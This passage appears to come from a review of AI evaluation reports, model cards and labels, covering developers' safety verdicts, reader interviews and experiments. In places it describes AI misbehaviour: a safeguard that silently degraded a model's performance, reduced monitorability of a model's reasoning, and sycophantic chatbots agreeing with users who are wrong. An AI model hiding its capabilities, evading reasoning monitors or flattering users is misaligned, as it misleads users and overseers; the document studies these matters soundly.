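Simula also found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines in safety, and that outsiders can't reproduce many of the companies' best benchmark results because the results depend on private testing software or very large computing budgets. Simula rated Anthropic's card more informative than its rivals' on comparisons with other models and on whether test questions had leaked into the training data, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about the leaks.

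One criticism concerned a safeguard described in the card, which made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. A firm considering the model could test it on such a task and wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to say that the safeguard instead sends such tasks to one of the company's Opus models.

### Verdicts without reasons

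In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and declared their models safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. They also didn't say what results would have changed their minds.

Stein-Perlman's biology example is OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Giving such help would have put them above its threshold for high risk. The report covered four tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to losing its usefulness, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. These results seem to be evidence that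 o3 had crossed the threshold, and Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of why OpenAI thought it hadn't.

OpenAI might have had a good reason. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding a novice through months of it, so a model could outscore experts on such questions and still be of little use to a terrorist. But a company that relies on this argument should say so, because it implies that even high scores on the four tests can't establish whether a model would be useful to a novice. Readers would then know to ask for a study with novices.

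The cyber example is Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, in which the company did explain why it chose its main tests, attacks on simulated computer networks. It reasoned that a model without these skills was unlikely to carry out attacks on its own or give experts meaningful help, so a low score would be reassuring. On one group of tests, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones. On another group of three, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that had already passed two of them.

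It would have been reassuring if Opus 4 had lacked this skill, but it seems to have had a good deal of it. That doesn't prove the model was dangerous, since a model might pass these tests and still fail against a well-defended company. But Anthropic's stated reason no longer supported its verdict, and the report didn't make clear what did.

Stein-Perlman also argues that companies' scores understate what their models can do. When Google DeepMind recalculated the score on its one test of AI research ability to allow for several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. On some research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but it had scored 0.51 in tests by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained why. He picked these examples because they looked bad,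 and admits that outsiders can't do a systematic analysis with what the companies publish.

He considers better elicitation costly, but says that explaining how a company interprets its results "should be easy". That is probably true if the company has a definite argument. If its staff relied on a general impression of many weak signs, explaining their interpretation would be harder and might reveal how uncertain they were.

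He also expected the results to have little effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions to train and release models, partly because he considered the companies' safety policies weak or vague. He saw little sign that the results helped governments either. If he is right, even a perfectly argued verdict might describe a decision that the company would have made anyway. According to the same reports, however, Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time, because it thought that only Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities.

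Even a full explanation would have left a lot of doubt about biology. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of the biology tests in Anthropic's reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Models soon reach the top of these tests, and it is unclear how much danger a high score indicates. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the stronger safeguards. When a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it needs less evidence to err on the side of caution than to declare the model harmless.

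### What later reports changed

Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, reports that within a few months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all begun to say that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. The companies now based their safety claims on filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops extremists from stealing the model.

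High scores in biology no longer contradict this kind of verdict, but readers now need evidence about the safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results with and without them. Suppose a model helps with 80% of dangerous requests without filters and 2% with them. The lower figure applies to ordinary users, but someone who has bypassed the filters or stolen the model would get help with 80%. A report that includes only the 2% doesn't show how much the model's safety depends on the filters. FAR.AI compared the reports on seven systems and found OpenAI's report on o1 the most transparent because it gave both results.

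Some of Anthropic's later reports also explain more of its reasoning. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 justifies the model's cyber safeguards by comparing it with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 less capable at cyberattacks than either model and gave it similar safeguards. If those safeguards are good enough for the Opus models, they should be good enough for Sonnet 5. This is a better argument than calling a new model safe because it is weaker than an old one, but the reader still has to find out whether the Opus models' safeguards are good enough.

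In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. It explained that disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, but it did not specify what evidence would raise the rating further.

Developers have also begun to report how well a monitor can spot signs of bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, which none of them did in 2025. Many models write out this reasoning before they answer, and the monitor is often another AI model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared the latest cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five indicators of how well this works. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report how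 much a monitor gains from seeing the reasoning. OpenAI later reported that monitors were notably less able to use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind published detailed results for Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI's admission of a decline deserves more weight than a reassurance would. But Anthropic defines and measures these properties differently, so readers can't tell from the three cards which company's models are easiest to monitor. Two people scored the indicators in this comparison and then consulted outside researchers, so another pair might have scored some of them differently.

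### The empty sections of earlier model cards

Only a few models have long system cards. Most models on public websites have a short model card or none. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

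The researchers searched each card for keywords that marked the usual sections. About 74% of cards covered training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Software that sorted sentences by theme found performance figures in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. These figures were usually totals for a whole test, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

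Most of these cards did not contain enough information for readers to decide whether to deploy the model or to understand how it fails. They were mainly useful to engineers who wanted to know how the model was built. The exact percentages are less certain, because a keyword search misses sections with unusual names. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names.

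Even a completed section may not show that the developer thought about its subject. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact had text generated automatically by the software that built the model. The energy figures in that text may still be useful.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand and checked each for 22 kinds of information. The documents came from Hugging Face, companies and the code-sharing site GitHub, and 30 of them were not presented as model cards. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% named unsuitable uses for the model, and fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with ethical problems. On average, the Hugging Face cards were no more complete than the documents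 not presented as model cards.

Bhat and colleagues describe this as a gap between what users need and what developers provide. But they took their list of needs from the original proposal for model cards instead of asking users, so some developers may have left out items that their users never wanted. Failing to list unsuitable uses is harder to excuse, because a business that adopts a model for the wrong job may not discover the mistake until it harms someone.

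Two of their examples show how much a yes-or-no question can miss. Both documents got credit for describing their models' intended inputs. One described its model only as trained on Dutch, so readers couldn't tell whether it would work on news, social media or transcripts of speech. The other was Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia warned that the model might fail in dark lighting and on objects that were smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden. Nvidia didn't say whether PeopleNet was good enough for a car park, but the warning about dark lighting would help someone running a car park judge that for themselves.

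### What the contents of a report cannot show

Bhat and colleagues first tried to judge how well each document covered a subject. Their raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether the information was there. Most of these studies make a similar compromise, so they measure how much a report discloses better than they measure its quality.

Checklists can't establish whether a report's contents are true. *STREAM* notes that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A checklist applied to Volkswagen's paperwork would have confirmed that the test results were reported without detecting the manipulation.

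A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on a certain kind of question. A developer writes five tests of 100 such questions each, runs them all and publishes only the one with the fewest failures. On average, the published failure rate will be about 6.6%. The report could include every setting, a sample question and a confidence interval, and get full marks for transparency, but readers couldn't see the problem unless they knew about the other four tests.

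Omissions are hard to interpret. A developer that doesn't describe its elicitation may have done it badly, or may have shared the details only with a government institute because publishing them would help attackers. Reed and colleagues allowed for this by giving credit when a developer withheld something for security reasons and an outside party vouched for it. A company whose public card gives little detail may also have sent the AI Office a much fuller Model Report.

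Publishing completeness scores may also change how developers write reports, for example by encouraging them to fill in the easiest fields, which seldom explain a verdict. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high score as proof of good testing, when it only means that they filled in the fields.

A report's contents also don't show how people used it. A hospital may have 200 pages of results on a model it chose for its price, while someone else may have decided against using PeopleNet in a car park because of one sentence about dark lighting.

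## What readers say they do with reports

Several research teams have asked readers how they use evaluation results. People who build products say they use published scores to shorten a list of models and then run their own tests. People who work on policy say they need short, clear conclusions, but they also want to know who ran the tests. The studies are small, and most asked about benchmark scores rather than whole reports.

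### Ruling models out

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States by video call in September 2024. All of them had either used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and the product group included a nurse and a venture capitalist. Hardy and colleagues chose some for their expertise, found others through professional contacts and posts on LinkedIn and X, and asked participants to suggest more.

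All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score carried more weight than a good one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist on a product team described colleagues working late to find out why a score had dropped before a release. But he got nervous when anyone proposed launching a product because of a benchmark score, and he wanted trials with test users as well.

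It makes sense to use scores to rule models out rather than to choose among them. Suppose 30% of the models a firm is considering would suit its job, and a benchmark passes 95% of the suitable models and 60% of the unsuitable ones. A model that fails has only about a 5% chance of suiting the job, so the firm can drop it. A model that passes has about a 40% chance, not much higher than the original 30%.

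Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a deployment but a high score does not guarantee one. Their evidence that a low score can stop a deployment is weaker than it looks, because the research engineer and the product scientist who provided it were both talking about models under development. A software developer in the product group said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

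His experience may be unusual. Hardy and colleagues labelled 10 passages in the transcripts as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and only 2 as describing a result that had no influence. One participant could account for several of these passages, and some of the decisions were probably about research rather than adoption.

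### Why researchers were more satisfied

Researchers were generally happier with benchmarks, mainly because their question was easier. They wanted to know whether a new method was better than an old one, and benchmarks are designed for that comparison. Researchers also had a professional reason to care about the score. The leader of an AI team said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark, and a PhD student described the goal in academia as pushing the number higher.

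Product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough to use, which they couldn't learn from a comparison between models. An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from these scores whether to rely on the models or wait until they reach 95%. If people score 60% on the same test, the models are doing very well. Participants often asked for a human score to compare with. Developers who have one could add it to their reports fairly easily.

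Many public tests also measured the wrong thing. The software developer complained that MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, was full of irrelevant questions and wrong answers. Another participant tested models against a safety policy specific to his company, so no public benchmark met his needs. Many participants were therefore building their own tests. A chief technology officer's company checked its models' output by hand instead of using automated tests, because the improvements it wanted were often too subtle for a benchmark to detect.

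Hardy and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of why people accept new technology. According to the theory, acceptance depends on whether people expect a tool to be useful, find it easy to use, have the support to use it, and think others expect them to use it. Benchmarks did well on everything except usefulness, which product and policy staff doubted. Social pressure may explain why developers keep publishing scores that many readers distrust. One participant said people run the popular tests because everyone else does, and the venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to propaganda.

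How useful readers find a report probably depends less on their job than on how closely the test resembles their task. A PhD student in the research group who worked on medical AI found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how models did in a clinic. People working on speech recognition were much happier with their standard measure, the number of words the system gets wrong, because users care about that too. If this is right, evaluators could satisfy more product teams by testing models on tasks closer to the teams' own, without changing how reports present their conclusions.

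The interviews have some weaknesses as evidence about readers in general. Hardy and colleagues interviewed several people who build their own benchmarks, and who therefore have a reason to find fault with public ones. Relatively few participants had decided against using benchmarks. The policy group had only three people. Even if half of all policy staff were content with benchmarks, a random sample of three would include none of them one time in eight, and this sample wasn't random. Participants may also have wanted to seem more careful than they are, since few people would admit to an interviewer that they chose a model from a leaderboard without checking further.

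More importantly for evaluation reports, the interviewers asked about benchmarks, not system cards. A product manager who finds a score useless might still value two pages on how the model fails.

### Building products on other companies' models

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found similar habits in a different group. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 people, most of whom built products on large language models supplied by other companies. Such developers resemble the readers for whom the EU's AI Act requires documentation. The team recruited participants through professional networks, LinkedIn, Bluesky and conferences. Participants' employers ranged from fewer than five staff to more than 500, and their products included tools for legal research, clinical notes and voice control in cars.

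Seven of the 19 participants looked at benchmarks or leaderboards when choosing a model, and one said this helped to narrow the search. Nobody reported using the large standard test suites to evaluate a finished product. One engineer who consulted leaderboards described such suites as "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Participants relied far more on people's judgement. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging its answers by feel, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 17 collected feedback from users.

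Teams could often collect test results but not act on them, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. When a product gave a bad answer, the team might not be able to tell whether the cause was its instructions to the model, the search system that supplied documents, or the model itself. The finding concerns teams' own tests, but it suggests a use for explanatory reports. If a developer had reported that its model often misses facts in the middle of long documents, a team that saw the same mistake would know to check the model first. A verdict that the model was fit for document search wouldn't help the team find the fault.

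Participants wanted detail for themselves but sometimes wanted a single number for other people. A data scientist working on content moderation chose to report an F1 score instead of separate precision and recall because her colleagues could follow one number even if they didn't know what F1 meant. A single number is easier to discuss in a meeting, but it can lead an employer to the wrong product, as it did with the two hiring tools.

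Van der Maden and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and others that helps explain why researchers and product teams differ. Of the people it covered, most of them academics, 77% ran evaluations mainly to report results in papers rather than to guide deployment. The study predates the boom in large language models that began in 2022.

*How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) describes interviews with organisations that use AI in health, justice and social protection. These organisations wanted to learn enough to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause a project, which for some is a more basic question than how well the model works. Cliniva, which provides health care to women, gave users a working prototype of its chatbot before rigorously testing the model's answers, because it first needed to know how users would react. Intelehealth, which supports remote doctors,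 treats how much doctors edit the AI's suggestions as a sign of quality.

No developer could have put these results in a system card, because they depend on the adopter's own users and staff. A card might still have helped Cliniva decide how much checking the prototype needed before patients saw it. Fuletra and You don't say how many interviews they did. They were collecting material for an evaluation guide, so they may have heard mostly from organisations that take testing seriously.

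### Which parts of a model card people read

Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022) surveyed eight people about model cards: two machine learning engineers, a lawyer, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a research intern, a policy manager who also did AI research, and someone responsible for making money from products. When asked what they most needed to know about a model, three mentioned the task or field it was for, two its training, and two how to use it. Limitations and the licence also came up. Test scores don't appear in the summary of these answers, although one respondent included them in a definition of a model card.

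Respondents ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among the parts of a card they looked at first. They also considered it one of the hardest to write, which may partly explain why so few cards on Hugging Face's site had a section on limitations. But the ranking is weak evidence of what people read, because it nearly matched the order in which the survey question listed the sections, and some respondents may have just accepted that order.

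The survey also tested reactions to three designs. Respondents found an ordinary card for a small language model concise and readable. Most found an interactive version overwhelming, and several felt the same about a simpler interactive one. Several suggested a basic card with the interactive material added for advanced readers, a kind of layered report. Some wanted more sections that open when clicked, while others disliked them.

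The full answers, in Hugging Face's *Appendix*, include complaints that cards are too technical, or mix information for engineers with information for everybody else. One respondent thought most cards were either too short or too long. Another said that customers need to know the licence terms and usually can't find them. A business has to reject a model it can't legally use, however well the model scores, so a line about the licence can matter more to an adoption decision than all the test results.

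### Technical readers and policy readers

*Evaluation Cards*, the project that audited public benchmark results, also interviewed potential users of its tool between February and April 2026. The abstract reports 10 interviews, but the main text reports 12 and an appendix lists 12 people, so 12 is probably correct and 10 is probably left over from an earlier draft. The team recruited them through its own contacts. Judging by their job descriptions, seven were technical staff and five worked on policy, though three of the five also had technical roles. Seven of the 12 were in North America, three in Europe and two in Asia.

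The interviewers asked people what they were trying to decide when they looked at evaluation results and what minimum information they needed. Four concerns came up repeatedly.

| Concern | What readers wanted to know | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Nearly all technical readers and most policy readers |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | Mainly policy readers |
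| Provenance | Who reported the score, and was it the developer? | All policy readers |
| Comparability | Can readers compare scores from different organisations or test conditions? | Both groups |

Technical readers wanted the specific settings and scoring rules so they could repeat a test or find out why two scores differed. Policy readers cared more about whether they could trust a score enough to use it. All five policy interviewees said that people in policy need clear takeaways because they have little time to work through technical details.

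Policy readers wanted more than a headline, however. Ten of the 12 interviewees, including all five in policy, discussed the detail that a report loses when it reduces a benchmark to a single score. A mathematics benchmark, for example, may have separate results for algebra and geometry. An official may want both a short conclusion and a breakdown, perhaps because a minister will ask about the conclusion and an adviser will have to defend it.

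The tool shows the same records in two ways. Research mode lists the missing settings and shows where different test conditions may explain different scores. Summary mode, which readers see first, replaces the list with a plain sentence explaining, for example, that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. It also adds short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main weakness and its intended use. The paper sometimes calls summary mode the policy mode, and the live Evaluation Cards site calls it Summary View.

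Neither of the tool's modes gives a verdict, such as a grade or pass mark, because whether a score is good enough depends on the use and on local law. A policy reader who wants a clear takeaway gets a clear warning about the evidence instead. That warning is enough for an adviser deciding whether to quote a score in a briefing, but an official who needs to know whether a model is dangerous would have to ask someone else.

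Interviewees liked the tool, and one called the time it saved "huge". But they came from the team's own network, and members of the team that made the tool interviewed them. The team plans to test it more systematically. Two of the five policy interviewees also run evaluations at a government agency to inform policymakers, and a third leads an evaluation team at another agency. These three know what officials ask them for, but they also write reports and may read them much more closely than officials do.

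### Writing for officials

The ten interviews in *Audit Cards* suggest that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Two interviewees said that policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to study a report and often read it only at a high level. One was a policy researcher and the other helped to deliver evaluations or develop standards for them, so this account of policymakers' reading comes from people who deal with them.

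Several interviewees also said that people judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. If officials do this too, a detailed account of the methods could influence even officials who don't read it. Auditors would read it and form an opinion of the evaluator, and that opinion would reach the officials. This would take time, so it would be of little help with a new testing company whose first report comes out during a crisis.

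In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei presents slides by a colleague, Ella Guest, on how the AI evaluation team at RAND, an American think tank, adapts its reports for policymakers. He assumes that a busy official may have a minute to read one page, so RAND's reports open with an executive summary. The team also tests many models on many benchmarks to give an overview of the field.

Wei thinks a score means little to these readers unless the report connects it to a risk model and a threshold, and then to an action an official can take, such as changing export controls. He also warns against comparing each new model only with the last, because this can hide a large increase in risk that a fixed threshold would make obvious. For example, if six releases in a row each raise the success rate on a dangerous task by five percentage points, the rate could go from 10% to 40% without any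 single report looking alarming.

When choosing what to test, RAND also asks whether showing that a model has some ability would get policymakers' attention and lead them to act, even if other abilities are more worrying in themselves. This is a strong form of decision-first evaluation, and it probably makes reports more likely to be used. But officials may hear less about dangers that don't fit their existing priorities, which is where Weiss thought research could be most useful to them. Wei describes how RAND writes its reports but not how officials have responded, so his talk is better evidence of what an experienced evaluator thinks these readers want than of what they do with reports.

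### Buyers, regulators and journalists

No participant in these studies is described as a procurement officer, a regulator or a journalist. People in those jobs could read reports quite differently from those who took part.

Public buyers may well rely on scores more than the product teams did. Hardy and colleagues recount that benchmarks began as a way to choose between computers, and that standard tests were especially important in the public sector, which had to compare suppliers fairly. Similarly, a city council buying a chatbot may have to explain its choice to a losing bidder, and a published score is easier to defend than an informal trial, even if the trial better predicted how the chatbot would work.

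Regulators have powers the interviewees lacked. An official at the EU's AI Office who finds a gap in a Model Report can ask the developer to fill it, while a product team usually has to run its own test or choose another model. The experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* expected authorities to eventually use evaluation reports to check whether companies comply with standards. Someone doing this check would probably read the methods sections more carefully than a policymaker who has only a minute to read the report.

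Journalists are important readers because many people will learn a report's conclusion only from a news story. The Evaluation Cards site has a guide for journalists with a three-minute fact-check and advice on avoiding exaggerated claims. A journalist on a deadline may have only three minutes, which is enough to check who reported a score but not to find an unfavourable result deep in a 200-page system card.

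## Experiments on how readers use cards and labels

Few researchers have run experiments to test whether AI evaluation reports change what readers understand or choose. Interviews only show what readers say they do, so researchers have to give people different documents and compare the results, or change a document and observe what follows. The closest studies are about model cards, and they did not check whether anyone made a good decision. Experiments with short labels and warnings on AI products are larger and better controlled, but most tested members of the public rather than organisations choosing a model. Older trials with drug advertisements and supermarket food did not involve AI, but they are more useful for comparing how people respond to a verdict and to the evidence behind it.

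### Working out what a model does

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, watched people read an ordinary model card and an interactive one. Both described a small language model for sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive or negative. On the interactive card, readers could test the model by typing in sentences or uploading their own data, and could see how accurate it was for different groups of examples.

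In the first of the study's two phases, ten experts, mostly in AI ethics or language processing, each spent an hour with mock-ups of the cards. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand the ordinary card or know what to do with it. They asked for less jargon and a prominent display of each group's size. One expert had thought the model did well on a certain group until noticing how few examples the group contained.

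Crisan and colleagues then built a working interactive card and tested it with 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Ten rarely or never wrote code, and the other ten wrote code at least weekly. Each analyst explored the ordinary card while thinking aloud, then watched a demonstration of the interactive card and explored it.

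Eight of the 20 readers could not correctly explain from the ordinary card what the model did. Four thought it did some general kind of text classification, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who got it right said they weren't sure. With so few people, the true share who would fail could be from about 22% to 61%. Even 22% would be bad, because someone who doesn't know what a model is for can't use a verdict on it or an explanation of its failures. Readers struggled partly because they had to combine two cards, one for the original model and one for the version adapted to sentiment analysis.

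Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to understand. The comparison was biased towards the interactive card, because everyone had already spent time on the ordinary card and the researchers demonstrated only the interactive one. It would have been fairer to show half the analysts the interactive card first and ask everyone the same factual questions. Crisan and colleagues point out that much of what helped, such as warnings and visual cues, would work just as well on an ordinary card.

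The analysts said they would read a card in stages. They would first use the overview to judge whether the model might suit their work, and one expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds. If the model looked suitable, they would try examples and then use the card to discuss it with colleagues. One data analyst expected to have six or seven cards open at once, mainly to rule models out and list those worth trying. Product teams say they use benchmark scores in much the same way. A reader who gives up after 40 seconds won't reach the evidence in a layered report, so a mistake in its opening summary could matter more than one further down.

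Warnings about ethics and misuse worked less well. The same data analyst took "bias" to be a statistical term related to overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its training data) rather than discrimination. Only one participant is quoted as making this mistake, but other readers with statistical training could easily make it too. A developer could prevent it by describing the error itself, such as by writing that the model labels neutral sentences about a certain religion as negative. Another analyst asked how anyone was supposed to know which uses were unintended. Two others opposed more detailed safety guidance because they thought it could give readers a false sense of security.

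### Adding model cards and counting downloads

Liang and colleagues, who analysed the contents of cards on Hugging Face, also ran a field experiment there. In November 2022 they added detailed cards to 42 of the site's 5,000 most downloaded models, each of which had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

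For comparison, the team picked 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged. The team measured average weekly downloads for the three weeks before and after the change, relative to each model's starting level, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the results. The effect of the cards is the change among the models that received them minus the change among those that didn't.

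The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart, with very different results.

| | Models given a card | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues describe the overall effect as a moderate increase. They suggest that American Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, since fewer people would have been looking for models. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't easily explain why the batches differed.

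Downloads of the 42 models rose by about 12% on average if every model counts equally, but by only about 3% if each batch is weighted by the precision of its estimate. The batches differ by more than chance would readily explain, so the cards may have helped some kinds of model much more than others, or something unrelated may have boosted the later batch. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), no longer mentions the experiment.

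Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies, which would be feasible. If downloads vary as much as they did in the later batch, researchers would need about 900 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise. Writing the cards for one group, at 40 minutes each, would take about 600 hours.

Even a precise result about downloads would reveal little about readers' decisions. A download shows that a person or an automated program fetched a model's files, but not whether anyone read the card, understood it or used the model for a suitable task. A longer card may increase downloads because it is easier to find in a search or includes code that people can copy. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, associates popularity with cards that help people understand a model, try it, find related work or code, and cite it.

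A good card could even reduce downloads, so it would look like a failure if judged by downloads alone. Suppose 1,000 people look at a model that would suit 300 of them. Without a card, 100 of those 300 download it, along with 200 of the other 700. With a card that explains the model's limits, 150 of the people it suits download it, along with only 50 of the others. Downloads fall from 300 to 200, but the share of downloaders whom the model suits rises from a third to three quarters.

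A complete card is also not a reliable sign of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected cards for 500 models and found only a weak correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance. If the new cards attracted downloads by making the models look professional, some users may have chosen worse models than they would have without the cards.

### Grades and traffic lights

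A label comes much closer to giving readers a verdict than a model card does. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, most of whom had trained AI models, about labels resembling the European Union's energy labels for appliances. Each label used colours to rate an image recognition model on qualities such as accuracy and energy use, and combined the ratings into an overall score. The interviewers also showed participants other documents about one of the models, including its research paper and model card.

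Participants found the label the quickest to use, and one software developer said it let him decide immediately. But some misunderstood the label. One thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely made things up, when it meant resistance to deliberate tampering with the input images. Another asked what a green rating meant for him. Fischer and colleagues counted 18 remarks showing confusion or misunderstanding about robustness and 15 about accuracy, though one person could make several.

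Some participants liked the idea of changing how much each quality counted towards the overall score. One said he would set the weights to match what his boss wanted. Adjustable weights partly answer Cronbach's objection that whoever adds up the results decides what matters, because the reader sets them. They do not help a reader who gives robustness a high weight believing it measures truthfulness.

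The choice of ratings may also affect what readers care about. When participants discussed the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy, and Fischer and colleagues think the labels drew their attention to it. But the interviewers had asked participants to rate the importance of each quality on the label, so this is weak evidence that a label would have the same effect on someone choosing a model at work.

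Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested simpler labels in a controlled experiment. She showed 100 adults in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some pictures had no label, and others had a red, yellow or green light meant to show how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Pfeuffer described the criteria but deliberately did not say what a product had to do to earn each colour. She paired products with labels at random, so the colour gave no information about the product.

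People still trusted products with green labels more than those with red ones, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them. Pfeuffer concludes that such labels communicate trustworthiness effectively, and wants the law to require them. Her results show that people respond to the labels, but not that the labels help them choose well. Participants had no other evidence about a product's trustworthiness, and a manufacturer that gave its own product a green label might have gained just as much trust. The evaluator's independence therefore matters more for a short verdict than for a report whose readers can check the evidence.

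People who rated their own AI knowledge highly responded more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. That would be sensible if the colours reflected careful testing, but in this experiment they were not based on any testing.

Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. If readers of evaluation reports react the same way, they may assume a system is average when an evaluator withholds a verdict because the evidence is too weak. It would be safer for the evaluator to write that the tests were inconclusive and explain why.

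### Warnings about a chatbot's behaviour

A warning can explain how a system fails without giving a verdict on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side.

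Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see one of three banners above the chat, or none. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A second added that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The strongest also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner made no detectable difference. The two explicit warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small. A randomly chosen person who saw a warning would have lower trust than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if warnings did nothing. Neither warning clearly changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

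Ibrahim and colleagues may overstate their findings when they conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but not how much it influences them. They had decided beforehand to treat a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They could do so in only one of the four comparisons for the two explicit warnings. The estimated effects on how right people felt were 0.08 and 0.09, roughly half the effects on moral trust, so the warnings may have had a small influence that even this large experiment could not detect.

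Another kind of disclosure did reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot, and those told that it was meant to persuade them were less persuaded. One possible reason for the different result is that people who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them can discount everything it argues, while people who know only that it may agree when they are wrong still have to work out whether they are wrong. If this is right, an evaluation report will help more by describing the circumstances in which a failure occurs than by just warning that the failure exists.

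An organisation that reads that a model is sycophantic also has options that a person in the middle of a chat lacks. It can choose another model, or keep this one away from customers who want advice on personal conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to warnings an adopter might pass on to its users than to the adopter's own decision.

The experiment on persuasive intent also showed that people often misremember labels. About one in five of those who received the disclosure did not recall it correctly. Of the people who had seen no label, 29.5% reported seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI. Surveys that ask readers which parts of a model card they looked at may be unreliable for the same reason.

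### A comparison from medicine

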